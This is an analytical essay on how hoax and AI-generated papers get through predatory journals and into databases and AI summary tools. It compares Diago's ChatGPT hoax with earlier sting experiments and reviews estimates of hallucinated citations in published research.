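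Bohannon's results add to that worry. He drew most of his sample from DOAJ, one of the selective indexes, and 45% of the DOAJ publishers that reached a decision accepted his paper. Journals belonging to Elsevier, Sage and Wolters Kluwer were among those that accepted it, although Elsevier said that it published its journal for another owner. PLOS ONE rejected the paper and was the only journal to raise the possible ethical problems, such as the missing information about the animals that supplied the cells. The 45% figure is out of date, because DOAJ later made all its journals reapply.

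Bohannon tested only open-access journals that charge authors. Hackett, Moulton and Raff (2013), in *Passing the test*, pointed out that without a control group of subscription journals, the results couldn't show that open access itself was to blame. Their own journal, *Biology Open*, had rejected the fake paper, so they had no grudge about the outcome. David Roos, a biologist whose complaint about one publisher had prompted the investigation, told Bohannon he strongly suspected that subscription journals would have done just as badly.

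Sorokowski, Kulczycki and colleagues (2017), in *Predatory journals recruit fake editor*, compared how three groups of journals choose editors, instead of how they choose papers. They invented a scholar called Anna O. Szust (*oszust* is Polish for "a fraud"), who had no journal articles, no reviewing experience and a list of books that did not exist. In 2015 they applied on her behalf to the editorial boards of 360 journals. Two postgraduates who did not know the study's purpose had picked 120 from Beall's list, 120 from DOAJ and 120 with an official impact factor in Journal Citation Reports (JCR).

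Forty journals on Beall's list and eight in DOAJ appointed her, but none in JCR did. Four made her editor-in-chief immediately. At least a dozen asked for money or proposed a profitable arrangement, and one publisher suggested giving her 40% of the revenue from a conference and keeping the rest.

About as many journals failed to reply in each group (65 on Beall's list, 67 in DOAJ and 72 in JCR), so non-replies cannot explain the gap between the groups. Among those that replied, 73% on Beall's list appointed Szust, compared with 15% in DOAJ and none in JCR. Sorokowski and colleagues counted acceptances cautiously, recording a rejection if a journal replied and then stopped responding, or tried to check her qualifications. Five of the journals they counted as accepting her later denied it, which is too few to change the overall result.

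These percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones for papers, because appointing an unqualified editor takes a journal less effort than processing a manuscript and brings in no fee by itself. But editors decide what a journal prints, so the contrast between journals on Beall's list and established ones is good evidence that they differed in more than reputation.

In 2018, Cobey, Rice and colleagues submitted an article that *Nature* had already published to 201 presumed predatory journals, 199 open-access journals and 202 journals that rely mainly on subscriptions (*Stress testing journals*, 2020). About half the journals received it as an ordinary Word manuscript, and the rest received the pages as *Nature* had printed them. Only four journals accepted it, which seems to contradict the results of all the other experiments. All four were in the presumed predatory group, and they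 made up 2% of it.

Only 46 of the 201 predatory journals replied in time, compared with 127 of the open-access journals and 135 of the subscription journals. Of these 308 replies, 291 were rejections and 13 were requests for revision. Even if all 17 replies that weren't rejections came from predatory journals, at least 29 of the 46 rejected the article, so at face value most of the predatory journals that replied made the right decision.

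The choice of article probably explains much of this. It was a study of predatory journals and carried the real name of David Moher, who is well known for studying them, so even an editor with low standards had reason to avoid it. The article was also good enough for *Nature*, so the experiment tested whether journals notice a duplicate, not how they treat bad science. Cobey and colleagues also stopped counting about a month after the last submission, while in Bohannon's experiment acceptances took 40 days on average and rejections 24. The early cutoff may therefore have missed more acceptances than rejections.

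Their results do help show how much credit a journal deserves for a rejection, which the other experiments leave open. Only 133 of the 291 rejections mentioned plagiarism or another ethical problem. The other journals turned the article down apparently without noticing the one thing wrong with it. Burgiss and colleagues seem too generous in treating their ten rejections as a sign that the journals' reviewing has academic merit. One of the ten journals rejected its ChatGPT paper for plagiarism, but three other journals that checked the team's papers for plagiarism found an overlap of only 2% or 3%.

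### Where the journals came from

Nearly all of these experiments took at least part of their sample from Beall's list, either directly or through Kscien's larger list. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each team had found its journals independently. The percentages apply to journals already under suspicion, not to open-access publishing as a whole or to bad journals that the lists missed.

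The journals in a sample also aren't always separate businesses. Burgiss and colleagues allowed up to three journals from one publisher, and found that many of the publishers shared addresses and staff. Four of their acceptances came from journals connected to OMICS, a publisher that US courts had ordered to pay $50.1 million for deceiving authors. If one office decides for several journals, the 55 acceptances represent fewer than 55 independent failures. Bohannon avoided part of this problem by submitting to only one journal per publisher.

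Segarra-Saavedra and colleagues drew their sample from invitations, so it is the closest to Diago's situation, since he too was answering spam. The sample is a useful guide to what would happen if a researcher replied to such an email, but it is less useful for estimating how common these journals are, because those that send the most spam are the most likely to be included.

In a smaller experiment, a group in Northeast India sent absurd papers to 27 journals, 20 of which came from lists that Indian universities recommended to their staff and students, according to the Mokokchung Times, a regional newspaper. One paper claimed that chocolate chip cookies make limbs grow. Twenty-three of the journals accepted a paper. The newspaper does not name the researchers, and its account has too little detail to be strong evidence. If the result is right, it suggests that the problem extends to journals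 that universities endorse, and someone should repeat the experiment with a published method.

### Acceptance, payment and publication

Almost all of these figures count acceptance letters. Bohannon withdrew his paper as soon as a journal accepted it, telling it he had found a serious flaw. Burgiss and colleagues never paid, and Segarra-Saavedra and colleagues stopped when the journal was ready to publish because a second publication could have endangered the original article.

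Some editors argued this made the test unfair. Malcolm Lader edited the Sage journal that had accepted Bohannon's paper and sent an invoice for $3,100. He took responsibility for the mistake but said the journal could still have rejected the paper during technical editing. Staff at a Japanese university's journal replied that their acceptance had no effect once the author withdrew the paper.

Lader's point is reasonable for a publisher that does careful technical editing, and ICMJE's standards allow a late rejection. But it is a weak defence of the reviewing, which was over by the time he sent the invoice. It also seems unlikely to apply to journals that accept a paper within days and ask for no changes. One journal in the Virginia Tech sample published the bubble sort paper without payment or any contact after submission, much as the obstetrics journal did with Diago's paper.

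These experiments provide only scattered evidence of how many accepted fakes would be published online. A journal that insists on payment would publish every accepted fake whose author paid, and no others. To measure this, a researcher would have to pay the fees and so help finance the journals under study.

Shen and Björk (2015), in *'Predatory' open access*, a study of how many articles predatory journals publish, accepted that these experiments show how deficient the reviewing often is. But they objected that the experiments reveal little about the quality of the average paper in these journals. A journal that accepts anything will print both nonsense and sound work, depending on what people submit. Finding out how much of each it prints requires reading a sample of its articles.

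## What ChatGPT added: comparison with hoaxes made without it

Diago used ChatGPT instead of writing his paper himself, but hoaxers were getting nonsense accepted long before ChatGPT existed. The physicist Alan Sokal did it in 1996 with an essay he wrote himself. Several later hoaxes resemble Diago's more closely, and comparing them with his helps show how much of the outcome was due to ChatGPT and how much to the journal.

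### Hoaxes from before the chatbots

In 2005 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote SCIgen, a program that produces nonsensical computer-science papers with graphs, figures and citations. One of them, Max Krohn, had co-founded the study guide SparkNotes, and according to MIT News, SCIgen grew out of a high-school essay generator from his work there. That April a conference accepted one of the program's papers, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy". The organisers took it as a non-reviewed paper, so its acceptance is evidence only about their own screening.

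In 2009 Philip Davis, who wrote for the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, sent a SCIgen paper called "Deconstructing Access Points" to the *Open Information Science Journal*. Its open-access publisher, Bentham Science, had been spamming him with invitations. The journal accepted the paper after four months and asked for $800. Kristensson (2010), in *Bentham open access journal accepted nonsense manuscript*, notes that no reviews came with the acceptance letter. Davis was to send his cheque to a post-office box in the United Arab Emirates, according to Science News' *‘CRAP’ paper accepted for publication*. The journal's editor later said he had never seen the manuscript and did not fully control what the journal accepted. Davis had sent one other SCIgen paper to a different Bentham journal. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Publisher Accepts Nonsense Manuscript for Dollars* (2009),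 he warned against generalising from his result to other open-access journals.

The 2014 hoax required only a word processor. In 2005 the computer scientists David Mazières and Eddie Kohler wrote a ten-page paper that repeats the sentence "Get me off your f—ing mailing list" throughout, including in the title, headings and diagram labels. In 2014 an Australian computer scientist, Peter Vamplew, sent it to the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Technology*, which had been spamming him. The journal accepted it with a rating of "excellent", asked him to add some more recent references and asked for $150, which he didn't pay. The only specific comment Diago received was also about references.

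In 2017, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic made a hoax paper from Wikipedia's article on mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, by replacing them with "midi-chlorians", the microscopic creatures that give Star Wars characters their powers. Neuroskeptic also reworded the text so that plagiarism software would not match it to Wikipedia. Three journals accepted the paper, and two seem to have taken it down within days of the announcement, according to Retraction Watch's *May the sting be with you* (2017). One of the three belonged to MedCrave, whose obstetrics journal asked "Dr. Pascual Chiago" for an article in March 2026.

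### How SCIgen differs from a language model

SCIgen uses a probabilistic context-free grammar, as Labbé (2014), in *Generation et detection automatique de faux articles scientifiques*, explains. This is a list of rules for replacing a placeholder with one of several options. The program starts with a placeholder for the whole paper and replaces it with placeholders for a title, an abstract and some sections. It replaces each section with sentence templates, and then fills the gaps in the templates with stock terms such as "Byzantine fault tolerance". The probability of producing a text by a particular series of replacements is

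P = p(rule 1) × p(rule 2) × … × p(rule n),

where each factor depends only on the placeholder that the program is replacing and not on the words around it. The grammar of each sentence is therefore correct, but one sentence has no connection in meaning with the next. Davis's paper introduces a new method for unifying web browsers and then remarks that "this method is generally adamantly opposed". In a 2005 article, MIT News quotes the students' aim, which was to maximise amusement and not coherence.

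A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT also chooses words by probability, but each choice depends on everything that came before it:

P = p(word 1 | request) × p(word 2 | request, word 1) × … × p(word n | request, words 1 to n−1).

ChatGPT writes by repeatedly choosing a probable next word (strictly, a fragment of a word). It learned the probabilities from an enormous body of text, while SCIgen's programmers wrote their rules by hand. The user's request and the earlier pages influence every new word, so ChatGPT can keep to one subject for six pages, and the subject can be obstetrics as easily as computing. But a probable continuation may be false, so ChatGPT could give Diago an invented 13.7% fall in birth anxiety as fluently as a real result.

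### Did the hoax need AI?

Diago doubted that ChatGPT made a difference, and the earlier cases support him. Nobody who had read the title of the 2014 paper could have accepted it in good faith, and if a journal's staff don't read titles, it doesn't matter how the author produced the rest. ChatGPT's speed was not new either, since SCIgen was free and almost instant. *Hoax exposes incompetence or worse at a Bentham OA journal* (2009) reports that Davis quickly made a paper complete with tables and references, and that he said it looked professional "until you read it".

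Diago also didn't use ChatGPT for what it does best, which is writing text that sounds reasonable. He asked it for absurdity and then added more himself. His hoax therefore shows very little about what AI can get past an editor, and a determined comic writer could have written much the same paper in an afternoon.

The argument that ChatGPT added something applies to hoax papers that are not meant to be funny. SCIgen only generates computer science papers. Neuroskeptic needed an existing article to disguise, and Bohannon needed biologists to help him plant errors in his cancer study. With a chatbot, one person with no training in a subject can produce a text on it within minutes, with the right vocabulary and the expected sections. Producing another on a different subject takes almost no extra effort. Burgiss and colleagues used ChatGPT this way to write papers that a novice might believe.

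A SCIgen paper's layout looks genuine at a glance, but a serious attempt with ChatGPT can produce a paper that still seems genuine after someone reads the abstract. This makes a large difference at a journal where a busy editor reads submissions quickly, but none where nobody reads them.

Saving the labour of writing also matters more at respectable journals. An author who wants a line on a CV from the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* is invoiced $2,949 whether or not a chatbot wrote the paper. Many established journals charge nothing to submit, so the labour of writing a presentable manuscript was the main limit on how many they received. A chatbot removes most of that labour, but editors and reviewers still have to spend as long on each manuscript as before, and perhaps longer if the faults are better hidden.

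### The "AI Incident" label

Contrary to Diago's view, the OECD database entry on the hoax attributes the harm directly to misuse of ChatGPT. But the page labels both the summary and the reasoning as AI-generated, and it carries a notice that the information does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries. Citing the entry as an OECD finding would therefore be wrong.

Still, the "AI incident" label has some merit. An AI system wrote the text, and the journal published it as research. The OECD's general definition of an AI incident includes harms that the use of AI leads to indirectly, so the journal's role does not rule the case out. A database meant to catch early signs of trouble should probably err towards including too much.

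The entry's account of the harm is much weaker. It refers to harm to communities and a breach of legal obligations without identifying a victim or a law. It lists business and the general public as affected, but no evidence has appeared that any patient, doctor or researcher relied on the paper. The clearest damage came from a production error by the journal, which put the hoax's title in another article's recommended citation. ChatGPT did what Diago asked, and a paper made by copy and paste would very likely have been received the same way. The entry is therefore wrong to use the word "directly", although "incident" is an acceptable category.

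### Detecting the two kinds of text

SCIgen was designed for amusement, but it was also used for fraud. According to Wikipedia's article *SCIgen*, academics, most of them in China, used it to make large numbers of fake conference papers, which got past many conference organisers and led to 122 retractions.

SCIgen papers were easy to find once someone looked for them, because a fixed grammar can only produce sentences from its own templates and so repeats the same phrases. Labbé lists three ways to use this repetition to detect them: searching Google for the phrases, grouping papers by similar wording, and training software to classify them. Grouping works because SCIgen papers resemble one another more than they resemble real papers.

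ChatGPT doesn't write from a fixed set of templates that can be searched for, and it words the same paper differently each time. Stockemer and Fakri found that plagiarism software doesn't help either. Some authors leave obvious traces, such as a chatbot's remarks about itself. In June 2025, Retraction Watch's (2025) list of papers with evidence of ChatGPT writing had nearly 100 entries. That is fewer than the retractions attributed to SCIgen, even though far more people use ChatGPT, so the list can only include the most careless cases.

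Editors came to rely instead on looking for citations of works that don't exist. Chatbots regularly produced these for several years, and an editor can check for them without knowing anything about the subject.

### How common invented references are

An invented reference can be very convincing. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), examines one that AI attributed to three psychologists who study mental health. The psychologists are real and have published together, the volume and page numbers are plausible, and the DOI begins like the cited journal's other DOIs, but the article does not exist. The feature also describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six reviews about mental disorders, with 176 references in total. Nearly 20% were fabricated, and 45% of the genuine ones contained errors. Diago's Sneakydez and Cheatillo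 were much easier to spot.

To find out how many such references get into print, *Nature*'s news team worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software to publishers. They took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, spread evenly over five large publishers: Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The software looked for every cited work and gave each publication a risk score. The score rose with the number of serious faults and their resemblance to mistakes in 20,000 papers the company had generated with two AI models.

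The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. In 65 of them, at least one cited work did not seem to exist. The suspect references in another 22 were genuine, and the journalists could not settle the remaining 13. Sixty-five out of 4,000 is about 1.6%. If the same share holds for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain invalid references.

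That figure is rough because it rests on only 65 cases. Chance alone could put it anywhere from about 86,000 to 141,000, even if the sample represented all publishing, which it doesn't. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because the software flagged a few hundred further publications that nobody checked by hand, and large publishers can afford better screening than small ones. But people garbled references long before chatbots, so a reference to a work that can't be found doesn't prove that AI invented it. Nick Morley of Grounded AI argues that the faults from 2025 differ in kind from those his team saw earlier. This is good evidence, though his company has a product to sell.

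Other counts differ widely. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and preprints and estimated that 2025 alone produced 146,932 hallucinated citations, a figure he calls conservative. They were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small and early-career teams. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues searched 97 million citations in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found just over 4,000 fabrications in almost 3,000 papers, according to Fortune (2026). The two audits covered different material, and Yin's included preprints that no journal had reviewed. The teams probably also required different levels of certainty before calling a reference fabricated. All three projects found a real problem, but its size is still uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

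A fabricated reference also does not prove that a paper is fabricated. Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare, began his audit after an AI tool inserted an invented source into his own work. In January 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reported a dental-journal article that cited a *Nature* paper attributed to him that he had never written. A co-author, Brett Duane, said that the citation came from a ChatGPT suggestion and did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected it in March. An article in another journal, on the misuse of websites where readers criticise published papers, cited a nonexistent work attributed to Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reported this and added that tips about fake references had risen sharply that year.

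### If chatbots stop inventing references

Fake citations may not remain a sign that a chatbot wrote a paper. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), published on 2 November 2026, re-tested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 newer models. One was a 2023 finding that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best models' fabrication rate is at or near zero. By the end of the month, the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) included the suggestion that hallucinated references may be a thing of the past.

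That is too optimistic about the literature as a whole. The faulty references already in print will stay until someone corrects them, and many people use older or cheaper models. A model that no longer invents references by accident may still invent them on request. But the improvement is large, and an editor who depends on this check should expect it to catch less and less.

Better models could make nonexistent citations useless to the editor as evidence of fabrication, even if the number of fabricated papers stayed the same. To use invented numbers, if 60% of fabricated papers and 2% of honest ones cite a work that doesn't exist, finding such a citation multiplies the odds that a paper is fabricated by 30. If better models bring the 60% down to 2%, finding one doesn't change the odds, and a clean reference list is no longer reassuring either.

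A paper with made-up data can have an entirely genuine reference list, and the cited works may not support the claims they are cited for. Sam Illingworth encountered a mild form of the second problem in April 2026, when he asked Claude to summarise his own study of poetry workshops about environmental change. The summary reported that poetry improves memory by 27%. Illingworth (2026) points out in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that the study did not look at memory and contains no such figure. This is one anecdote about a summary rather than a published paper, but checking that the article exists would not have revealed the error.

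*On citations, AI, and 'not reading'* (2025), an essay by a scholar at Birkbeck, University of London, argues that AI is not the core problem, because academics already used references as a signal and not only as a source of knowledge. This is largely true, since a long list of references suggests that the author has read widely, and readers seldom check. With a chatbot, an author can give the same impression by citing real works without having read any of them.

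### Submissions to reputable journals

Editors at established journals already spend time checking for fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of them. She runs each manuscript through plagiarism software, looks at references that only partly match published bibliographies, and searches for the suspicious ones herself. She did none of this before 2025. She does not let authors she catches resubmit the work.

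Computer science has a similar problem on a larger scale. The company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and flagged 9,000 for people to check. About 1,000 manuscripts contained at least one flagged citation. The organisers rejected those with confirmed hallucinations but would not say how many there were. The share of papers with a potentially hallucinated citation rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025 among nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three other computer-science conferences.

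It is not clear how well this screening works. Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, says its software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submitted manuscripts as in published ones, which suggests that publishers stop most of them. Yin concludes that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction. Both could be right about the places they looked at. A rejected paper can also be published elsewhere. In June 2025 Retraction Watch linked to a case in which one journal had rejected a paper for AI use and fake references and another had published it almost unchanged. Predatory journals are an obvious destination for such papers, so careful screening at good journals may increase the number they receive.

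These figures measure only bad references. AI writing in general is harder to count and often harmless. Many researchers use a chatbot to correct their English, and most publishers allow some use if the author discloses it. Anna Wexler, who teaches medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania and edits a bioethics journal, objects to articles that sound better because of AI although the underlying argument isn't there. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), she says AI has given them "a kind of sheen". An editor could have rejected Diago's paper on its title, but to reject one of these articles, somebody who knows the field has to read it through and work out what is missing.

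## What happens to a fake paper after publication

Readers almost always find papers in obscure journals through search engines and databases, not by browsing the journals' websites. Diago's paper was in at least one database by early February 2026, less than three months after he submitted it. By then an AI research assistant was also summarising it as a real study.

There is plenty of evidence that databases index fake papers, some evidence that other papers cite them, and very little about whether readers believe them. A database can list a fake paper for years without anyone citing it, and a citation doesn't prove that the paper misled anyone, because authors sometimes cite papers they haven't read or cite a paper as an example of fraud.

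### From the journal's website to an AI summary

On 2 February 2026, three days after Diago's post appeared, WHSLA's blog for health librarians published a summary of his paper by Elicit, a research tool that finds papers and summarises them with a language model. The summary described significant cognitive and emotional benefits for pregnant mathematicians and gynaecology students. It also described a sample of 120 participants, 60 from each group, "demonstrating robust sample diversity".

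The paper could get this far without anyone judging it after the journal did. The usual route has four steps:

1. The journal puts the article on its website and deposits the title, the author's name and other details when it registers the DOI.
2. OpenAlex collects these details in bulk. Its software creates a record for the paper and tries to match each reference to a paper it already lists.
3. Elicit uses OpenAlex as one of its sources, so the paper becomes available to Elicit's users too.
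4. When a user asks about the paper, a language model summarises the text. Its task is to report what the paper states, and this paper stated that 60 pregnant women had taken part in an experiment.

Google Scholar finds papers using crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy what they find. Haider, Söderström, Ekström and colleagues (2024) explain in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* that the service's conditions for including a paper are mainly technical. Anyone can upload a paper for it to index, even without an academic post, and users cannot limit a search to peer-reviewed work.

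Each of these steps is reasonable on its own. A database could include few papers if its staff had to read them all. But each step relies on the one before, and the only people who were supposed to assess Diago's paper worked for the journal.

Elicit's model probably processed the full text, because its summary gives the number of participants as 60, which is not in the abstract but matches the Spanish press account excerpted by Briefly. If so, the model's input also included the impossible results and perhaps the joke references, but the summary mentions neither. The praise for diversity, whether it came from the paper or the model, is wrong because every participant was a pregnant mathematician or a gynaecology student.

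This is a single summary. The blog's version misspells "metaphors" and "Ovary", which suggests that the librarian retyped it, so the wording may be slightly off.

The evidence that the paper was indexed is stronger for OpenAlex than for Google Scholar. A reader who commented on Diago's post for Retraction Watch reported the OpenAlex record and gave its address. Elicit's summary supports this, since Elicit must have found the paper somewhere. The only source for the Google Scholar listing is WHSLA's post, which credits a commenter, but the comment about the OpenAlex record doesn't mention Google Scholar. The listing is still likely because Google Scholar requires so little to include a paper.

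### Side effects

The same reader found that OpenAlex had recorded two of the paper's references. Both were real articles by researchers at Islamic Azad University in Iran, from the list that the reviewer had told Diago to cite. Each gained a citation from a paper about mathematics and childbirth. If whoever wrote the review wanted to collect citations, the method worked, and it would work on a larger scale with authors too anxious to argue.

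OpenAlex dropped the invented references, presumably because it had nothing to match them to. Its record therefore looks more respectable than the paper, since it lists two genuine articles on an unrelated subject and omits Sneakydez and Cheatillo, who appear in the PDF's reference list.

OpenAlex also classed the paper as "diamond" open access, a label for journals that charge neither readers nor authors. The label is wrong because the journal charges a fee, although, as the reader pointed out, Diago never paid it.

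According to the reader's comment, another article in the same issue has a misprinted citation that combines the hoax's title with the real article's DOI. If someone copied that citation, software that matches references by DOI would credit the right article, but a person who searched for the title would find the hoax. The comment includes the article's address, so anyone can check the citation as long as the journal hasn't changed the page.

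The invitations are better documented. In an email of 28 January 2026, *Obstetric Paradoxes and Didactic Equations*, Martin (2026), who signed as conference manager, told "Dr Pascual Chiago" that a review of recent literature had identified his work as relevant to a gynaecology meeting in May, and asked whether he was open to "a brief academic exchange". The email went to the two addresses, one for Diago and one for Chiago, that the journal had used for its payment reminder in November. The sender could have copied them from the article or obtained them from the journal.

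On 16 March two obstetrics journals asked Chiago for articles, according to his own comment under his post. Both told him that his contribution would greatly enrich the issue. Mailing software probably generates such emails by filling in a name and a title, so they do not show that the hoax fooled anyone. The requests suggest that spammers use published papers to find addresses.

Another reader noted that the paper has comments on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published research. A warning there helps only people who look for it, and Elicit's summary of the paper had no warning. A formal retraction would be more useful because databases could copy the notice automatically, as they did the paper, but the journal is not known to have issued one.

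### How many fake papers databases hold

Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for two phrases that ChatGPT often used at the time, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data", and found 227 papers. They set aside 88 because the use of AI was legitimate or declared, which left 139. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the selective indexes, 19 were in journals inside them, and the rest were student and working papers.

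Many of the papers also appeared at more than one web address. The 20 on health were at 46 addresses and the 27 on the environment at 56, so a retraction by the original journal would leave other copies online.

This study is now mainly of historical interest. Like Retraction Watch's list of papers with traces of ChatGPT, it identified only the most careless authors, so it can't be used to estimate how common such papers were, then or now. The word "fabricated" in its title is also stronger than the evidence supports. The team showed that the authors had not declared their use of a chatbot, but some of the papers may still describe real research.

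In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used a different trace, the few names that a chatbot tends to repeat when asked to invent an expert. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, gave the name "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of 30 requests for a single expert. In 23% of requests for two experts, it paired her with "Marcus Chen". Real people have these names too, so in each case they documented, Brzozowski and Chung looked for a person of that name in the stated field and at the stated institution, and found nobody.

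Their largest find was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, where anyone with a free account can upload a document and get a DOI. They searched it for two journal titles that had turned up alongside the invented names. This produced 1,655 papers that claimed to come from journals with no entry in Crossref and no identifiable publisher. (Websites with those titles do exist. They print DOIs that lead nowhere, and borrow the serial number of a genuine Chinese journal.)

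The papers carried publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but uploaders can choose those dates. They cannot change the date on which DataCite registered each paper's Zenodo DOI, which for 99% of the papers fell in March or April 2026. This is very strong evidence of backdating, and the rate of about 25 uploads a day for two months suggests automation.

The false dates and missing journals show that the collection is fake. The author names, which led Brzozowski and Chung to it, are weaker evidence. "Elena Vasquez", the most frequent author, appears on only 77 of the 1,655 papers, and none of the other frequent authors has a name that the tested chatbots tended to produce.

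A DOI also does not guarantee that every database will list a paper. As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 Zenodo papers. Press coverage can give the opposite impression. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) quotes the preprint's statement that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index these names without verification. That is true of some other papers, including two on Semantic Scholar by "Elara Voss", a name that GPT models often generate.

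OpenAlex has had the same problem. In February 2025, the librarian Schubert (2025) reported in *"Ghost authors" at Stockholm University in OpenAlex* that the database listed authors under his university who had never worked there. Most of their articles were in Indonesian journals, and the language struck him as somewhat AI-generated. A university that counts its publications from OpenAlex would have to find and remove such entries.

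### Papers under real researchers' names

Other fake papers carry the names of real academics who had nothing to do with them. Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar alert that an article on AI and sustainable development had been published under his name. He told Times Higher Education that he could easily have written on that subject, but that one look at the text and references showed it was AI-generated.

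In November, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) summarised a Times Higher Education investigation in *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招*. When Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, it replied that the article was gone. But the journal had only replaced his name with someone else's, and it changed the name again two days later. Said also found two sister journals with the same editors, one of which had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. NBC News had reported in May on a network of fake journals that used real professors' names.

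The University of Lausanne's *The Threat of AI-Generated Fake Research Papers* reports a similar case, in which a professor named Zavolokina found fake papers under her own name on Google Scholar. The Ethics Blog (2025), from Uppsala University, describes another, a fake study of children with cancer that named real researchers as its authors and had no ethics approval, funding or stated location. The blog suggests that the journal's owners wanted to attract paying authors, since a cheating researcher would have used his or her own name.

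The best evidence for that explanation comes from Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens. In December 2023, the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* published "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age" under his name. *False authorship* (Spinellis, 2025) describes how he downloaded all 220 articles on the journal's website and ranked them by their number of in-text citations, because he expected AI-written articles to have few.

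He read the 53 articles with the fewest citations and judged at least 48 of them to be mostly AI-generated. The ten with the most citations all seemed to be by people. If his judgement and the detection software he used as a check were reliable, at least a fifth of the journal was probably fake. The rate of nine in ten among the 53 can't be applied to the whole journal, because he picked those articles for looking suspicious.

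The first five articles in the first issue were all AI-generated and carried the names of academics at established American universities. The journal stopped publishing such articles after its first 52 papers. At least two of the supposed authors had been dead for years. It looks as if the owners filled the early issues with impressive names and then, once the journal seemed established, relied on customers, many of them in Indonesia, who could pay its $500 fee. One author's account to Spinellis suggested that the editors also published ready-made articles and then invited people to add their names.

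Dominy (2026), in *Identity Theft in Academia*, calls the falsely attributed papers the largest group in the journal and the genuine ones a minority. Spinellis's figures do not support this, because the falsely attributed papers are all among the first 52 of 220, and he did not read most of the others.

The journal went offline a few days after Spinellis publicised the case. It later returned with only his article missing, and the DOIs of all its articles, including his, were still registered when he wrote up the case.

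### How often other papers cite them

At least eight of the 220 articles in that journal had been cited by the time Spinellis published his analysis. A paper about migrant domestic workers in the Middle East, published in Springer Nature conference proceedings, cited one of the AI-generated articles. More of the citations came from what look like other predatory journals. According to Dominy, the article under Spinellis's name had three citations, a figure that does not appear in Spinellis's paper.

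These numbers are small, but other fake papers have been cited even less. Brzozowski and Chung describe a profile on ResearchGate, a social network for researchers, with 35 papers on subjects from oil refineries to medical imaging. Several list co-authors with names that chatbots often generate. As of May 2026, none of the 35 papers had been cited. The Zenodo papers cite real research, but Brzozowski and Chung found that they did not yet appear in real papers' "cited by" lists. Haider and colleagues did not count citations.

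Fake papers have been cited, at least once in a reputable publisher's proceedings, but nobody has measured how often this happens. People found individual cases by searching after they had been impersonated, and an obscure fake with no famous name on it is less likely to be noticed. An anonymous reader of Diago's post claims to have published hoax papers under the names of pets and says one has been cited, but gives no title to check.

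No research paper is known to rely on Diago's findings. People who study hoaxes will probably cite his paper, and a citation count does not distinguish their citations from approving ones. Google Scholar's ranking favours highly cited papers, so articles that cite the hoax to criticise it could make it easier to find.

### Do fake papers mislead anyone?

Databases count a fake paper's citations automatically, but nobody records which readers believed it. Most of those readers never learn that it was fake, and those who do have little reason to say so. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that few readers are fooled.

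The clearest case is the one that alerted Spinellis. A colleague found the fake business article through Google Scholar and, going by its title and Spinellis's name without reading it, asked him to summarise it for the newsletter of their university's MBA programme. Google Scholar listed the article as the first result for "Spinellis business" and linked to a copy on Semantic Scholar. The colleague wrongly thought Spinellis had written the article, but there is no sign that he believed anything in it, and Spinellis kept it out of the newsletter. Spinellis points out that a young academic applying to a department where nobody knew their work might not be so lucky.

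The mistake became public in April 2026, when the cardiologist Eric Topol warned his more than a million followers about a fake paper on AI in digital health that carried his name. The paper, the journal and the publisher disappeared within hours. But the journal had also listed real academics as the paper's editors without their knowledge, and some people took them for accomplices. Zarnie Khadjesari of the University of East Anglia, one of those named, told Dominy that the experience was "exhausting and emotional". The false names caused this harm, not anything the paper claimed about medicine.

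These papers are most likely meant to deceive authors looking for a journal. Spinellis contacted the authors in the journal he studied, and at least one seemed not to know what kind of journal it was. It is unknown whether a famous name in an early issue had persuaded any of them to pay.

Nobody is known to have believed Diago's paper. The librarian who printed Elicit's summary knew that the paper was a hoax, and no one has reported Elicit offering it in answer to an ordinary question about pregnancy. The title would make most readers suspicious. A fake trial of a plausible treatment would be more dangerous, because a summary could leave out whatever might have alerted a careful reader.

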